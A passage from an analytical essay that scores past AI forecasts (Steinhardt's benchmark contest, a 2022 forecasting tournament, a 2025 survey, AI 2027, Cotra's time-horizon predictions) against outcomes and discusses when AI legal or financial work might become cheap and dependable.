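The automated coder and the superhuman researcher are milestones for work done inside AI companies. To date cheap legal or financial analysis, a forecaster must also assume how quickly AI that excels at research can become skilled at law or finance. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that its top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028, so it expects this step to be short. But training for legal work needs realistic cases, expert judgements and examples of advice that went wrong, and law firms keep most of these confidential.

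None of the three definitions requires AI to be cheap. An AI company might pay $10,000 for a day of automated research if it led to a better model, but a client wouldn't pay that for work a lawyer does for $1,000. On the most optimistic forecast, the first AI able to do the lawyer's work would arrive in late 2027. If it cost $10,000 then and the price fell tenfold each year, the cost would become trivial between late 2029, when it would be $100, and late 2030, when it would be $10.

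Automated research could shorten these waits by finding more efficient algorithms, but it could also lengthen them by making chips more valuable. If an hour on a chip is worth $50 to a developer for its own research, a law firm won't be able to rent that hour for $5.

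## How earlier forecasts turned out

Most of the forecasts in the last two sections are for dates still in the future, so they can't be scored yet, but many older forecasts have come due. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Machines still can't do that, but one famous wrong forecast is little evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general.

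Better evidence comes from numerical forecasts recorded in advance and checked later. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts of four benchmark scores, and judged the first round in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Epoch AI scored forecasts for 2025 from 421 people who answered a survey on the website AI Digest. Kokotajlo's group graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

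| Forecaster and date | Question | Forecast | Result | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work | By 1985 | Not yet | Slower |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Faster |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | Faster |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI wins Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened | Faster |
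| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | As forecast |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Faster |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Slower |
| AI Digest survey | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Faster |
| AI Digest survey | Americans who call technology the top national problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% | Slower |
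| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Slower |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly faster |

### The surprise in mathematics

When Steinhardt's forecasters began, the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 6.9%. They didn't expect a model to pass 50% until 2025, but one did in 2022. Steinhardt had thought even their 2025 forecast surprisingly high. He also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. The score models reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

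Luck partly explains the size of the 2022 miss. A model called Minerva scored 50.3%, and the result appeared on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Scores on a single benchmark can jump like this, so one closing date is a poor test of a forecaster. The expectation that reaching 50% would take until 2025 was wrong regardless of the closing date.

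The tournament results show the same pattern. Its AI questions included MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given the four actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a 1-in-500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' forecasts about 1 in 32,000. But language models improved faster than either group expected, which affected all four results, so it is fairer to count one large mistake than four.

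Forecasters then adjusted their predictions. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts for June 2023. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that accuracy on MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU score fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Forecasters on Hypermind, the platform that had hosted his contest, again gave far too low a probability to a high MMLU score.

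In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was almost exact on two of five benchmarks. It was 20 points too low on Cybench, partly because respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, which made them an unusual group, so their accuracy doesn't show that AI researchers in general would have done as well.

### Time horizons in 2026

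Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, came third among the 421. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. She extrapolated the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours, which gave a little under 20 hours, and added a few hours in case the recent, faster trend was real.

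By 5 March she considered this much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR's collection included 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. She raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

METR's November estimate of about a working week is near the top of her January range, although it comes from a new set of tasks. Going from 24 to 40 hours takes only 0.74 doublings, or less than three months at the current pace, while going from 40 to 100 hours takes another 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months. Her March correction may therefore turn out to be too high.

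Cotra also made ten forecasts about particular tasks. She gave five of them an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of 2026 and the other five a 20% chance, so she expected about five successes. In her mid-August review, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she estimates that AI is reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. Models had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad. Two other successes were debatable, a simple visual novel and a mathematics paper whose results AI could probably find but not explain well enough to publish. That makes two to four successes after 60% of the period, when an even spread would have produced three. This count is consistent with her forecasts, and her estimate of a faster pace depends mainly on her judgement of how easily models completed the mathematical tasks.

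She saw no public example of an AI organising a child's birthday party, one of her 80% tasks, and organising a wedding for 100 guests was clearly out of reach. Both tasks consist of easy steps that depend on other people's replies.

Another measure covers work that a model does without writing out its reasoning, which costs less because the answers use few tokens. *Think Fast*, a 2026 study, forecast that the 50% horizon for such work could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. When the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra in September, they put its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes (*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*).

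That result is less certain than it looks, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, leaving too few hard tasks to fix an upper limit. On the short-answer benchmarks, the fitted curve gave two and a half hours. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had mastered gave nine minutes. The median is two to three minutes on the 16 benchmarks that still yield a usable horizon individually, but these exclude the tests that were easiest for Astra. Astra has probably passed the seven-minute forecast more than a year early, though by how much is unknown.

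### *AI 2027* and the forecasts of practical effects

The AI Futures Project concluded in early 2026 that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of that pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The percentage depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged over categories because seven of its 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's 80% time horizon progressed at 104% of the pace in the group's model, but only 66% of the pace in the graph the group published, which contained an error.

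The speed-up in research from AI was behind the pace in *AI 2027* at that point, mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Then METR published its study of Anthropic, and thezvi now thinks reality is several months ahead of the scenario. He adds that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

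By METR's main estimate, AI is speeding up work on algorithms more than the scenario predicted, but by its lower estimate it is not. In the main estimate, AI accounts for most of a twofold acceleration, which implies that it makes Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If better algorithms account for half of that progress and the other half is unaffected, work on algorithms must be 2.4 times as fast. The lower estimate, which includes other developers' models, implies that AI makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast and, on the same assumption, work on algorithms 1.6 times as fast.

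Revenue is the clearest forecast of an economic effect that can now be checked, and the survey's respondents, who were unusually optimistic about AI, still predicted barely half of the true figure. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting value of $4.7 billion based on figures from August 2024. The rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth to the later figure, their median would have been about $22 billion, which would have cut the error by two fifths. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

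By contrast, the forecasters overestimated how much technology would worry the public. Some of those who predicted that more than 5% of Americans would name it as the top national problem expected its effects on jobs, along with fears about safety, to cause alarm. By the end of 2025, the share had not passed 5%. This is only indirect evidence about jobs, because people can lose work to AI without calling it the country's biggest problem.

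Kokotajlo's earlier essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, also erred in both directions. In 2021 he predicted that AI would beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but it did so in 2022. Astral Codex Ten describes the essay as remarkably accurate, but says the rise in AI-written propaganda that he expected did not appear.

### Forecasts that are still open

Several forecasts can be checked within weeks or months. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this into a testable claim and gives it about a 6% chance. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also makes a forecast about large software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

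| Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Latest evidence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | Longest 50% time horizon | 24 hours | About 40 hours | 31 December 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Speed-up of software research | 1.9-fold | About 1.6- to 2.4-fold at Anthropic | End of 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (experts) | About 7.5 hours, converted from the 50% horizon | End of 2026 |
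| Redwood Research | 50% horizon on easily checked software projects | Years to decades | No comparable measurement | End of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Early 2027 | Not yet | Early 2027 |
| *Think Fast*, 2026 | 50% horizon without written reasoning | 7 minutes | Probably 15 to 40 minutes | 2028 |

### Have forecasters been too slow on benchmarks and too fast on usefulness?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI largely agrees in its review of the 2025 survey, but treats revenue as a possible exception.

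Revenue is hard to treat as an exception, because it is the best-measured practical effect in the record. Forecasters underestimated it twice, in the survey and, slightly, in *AI 2027*. They overestimated public concern and propaganda. The assessment of research uplift changed within a year. Simon's forecast was far too early, but he was predicting what machines would be able to do, not how widely people would use them. The practical half of the pattern, that forecasters overestimate practical effects, therefore has little support.

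The benchmark half holds up better, but selective memory and the choice of questions both make it look stronger than it is. People who cite Steinhardt's contest usually mention MATH and MMLU and leave out the other two benchmarks. Progress was only somewhat faster than forecast on a video test, and it was slower than forecast on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering.

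A fairer count uses every benchmark or contest result from the first round of Steinhardt's contest, the tournament's four headline AI questions and the 2025 survey. Progress was faster than forecast in nine of these 13 results, slower in two and almost exactly as forecast in two. Seven of the nine underestimates date from 2021 and 2022, and MATH and MMLU each appear twice. Forecasters did tend to underestimate language models at that time, but the 2025 results show only a weak tendency to do so.

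Counting everything still leaves a bias in what organisers ask about. They tend to pick benchmarks that models currently fail and that developers are working on, because questions about scores that won't change are dull. Cotra acknowledges a related problem with her ten tasks. She chose them partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Questions about negotiating with a difficult supplier or calming an angry client might have shown much slower progress, if organisers could have found a way to score them.

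On the tournament's other questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumes nothing will change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The same people who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters) or 0.60 million tonnes (experts) in 2024, but the total was 0.01 million. They weren't pessimistic about technology in general, so it would be a mistake to correct every technological forecast towards faster progress.

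### What the record says about cheap, dependable work

Most of the scored AI forecasts concern the first of the four conditions, whether AI can do a task at all. The Institute's forecast of the 80% time horizon comes closer to addressing dependability, and that horizon seems to be growing faster than the Institute's experts expected. But METR measures the horizon on software tasks, and OpenAI's records imply an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes on real research work.

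Redwood Research's forecast is useful because it separates ability from reliability. Its author expects a 50% horizon of years to decades on easily checked software projects by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. If both parts prove right, even an excellent record of forecasting 50% horizons would be almost no help in predicting when a firm can stop checking the work.

Forecasts of AI's cost have hardly any track record. None of the contests described here scored a forecast of what AI costs to run. Revenue can't be used to measure price, because it is price multiplied by use. The companies' 4.8-fold revenue growth in 2025 could have come from constant prices and 4.8 times as much use, or from a tenfold price cut and 48 times as much use. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that the fastest price declines might not last, and later studies did find slower declines, but the warning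 can't be scored because it gave no number or date.

The tournament did include a cost forecast for another technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The example shows that well-informed people can overestimate how quickly a working technology gets cheaper. It doesn't suggest that AI prices will stall, since they have fallen much faster than hydrogen's.

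The record also can't settle the argument between people who expect transformative AI in 2027 and those who expect it in 2050. In the 2025 survey, accuracy barely depended on when people expected high-level machine intelligence. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks. Combining forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the tournament's medians didn't beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

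The record of earlier forecasts supports using the recent trend to estimate when AI will first be able to do a well-specified, checkable task. The estimate could be off by months or perhaps as much as three years, and AI is more likely to succeed earlier than estimated than later. The record doesn't show how to make a similar adjustment to forecasts of when a client will be able to buy a legal opinion for 1% of the usual fee and rely on it unread.
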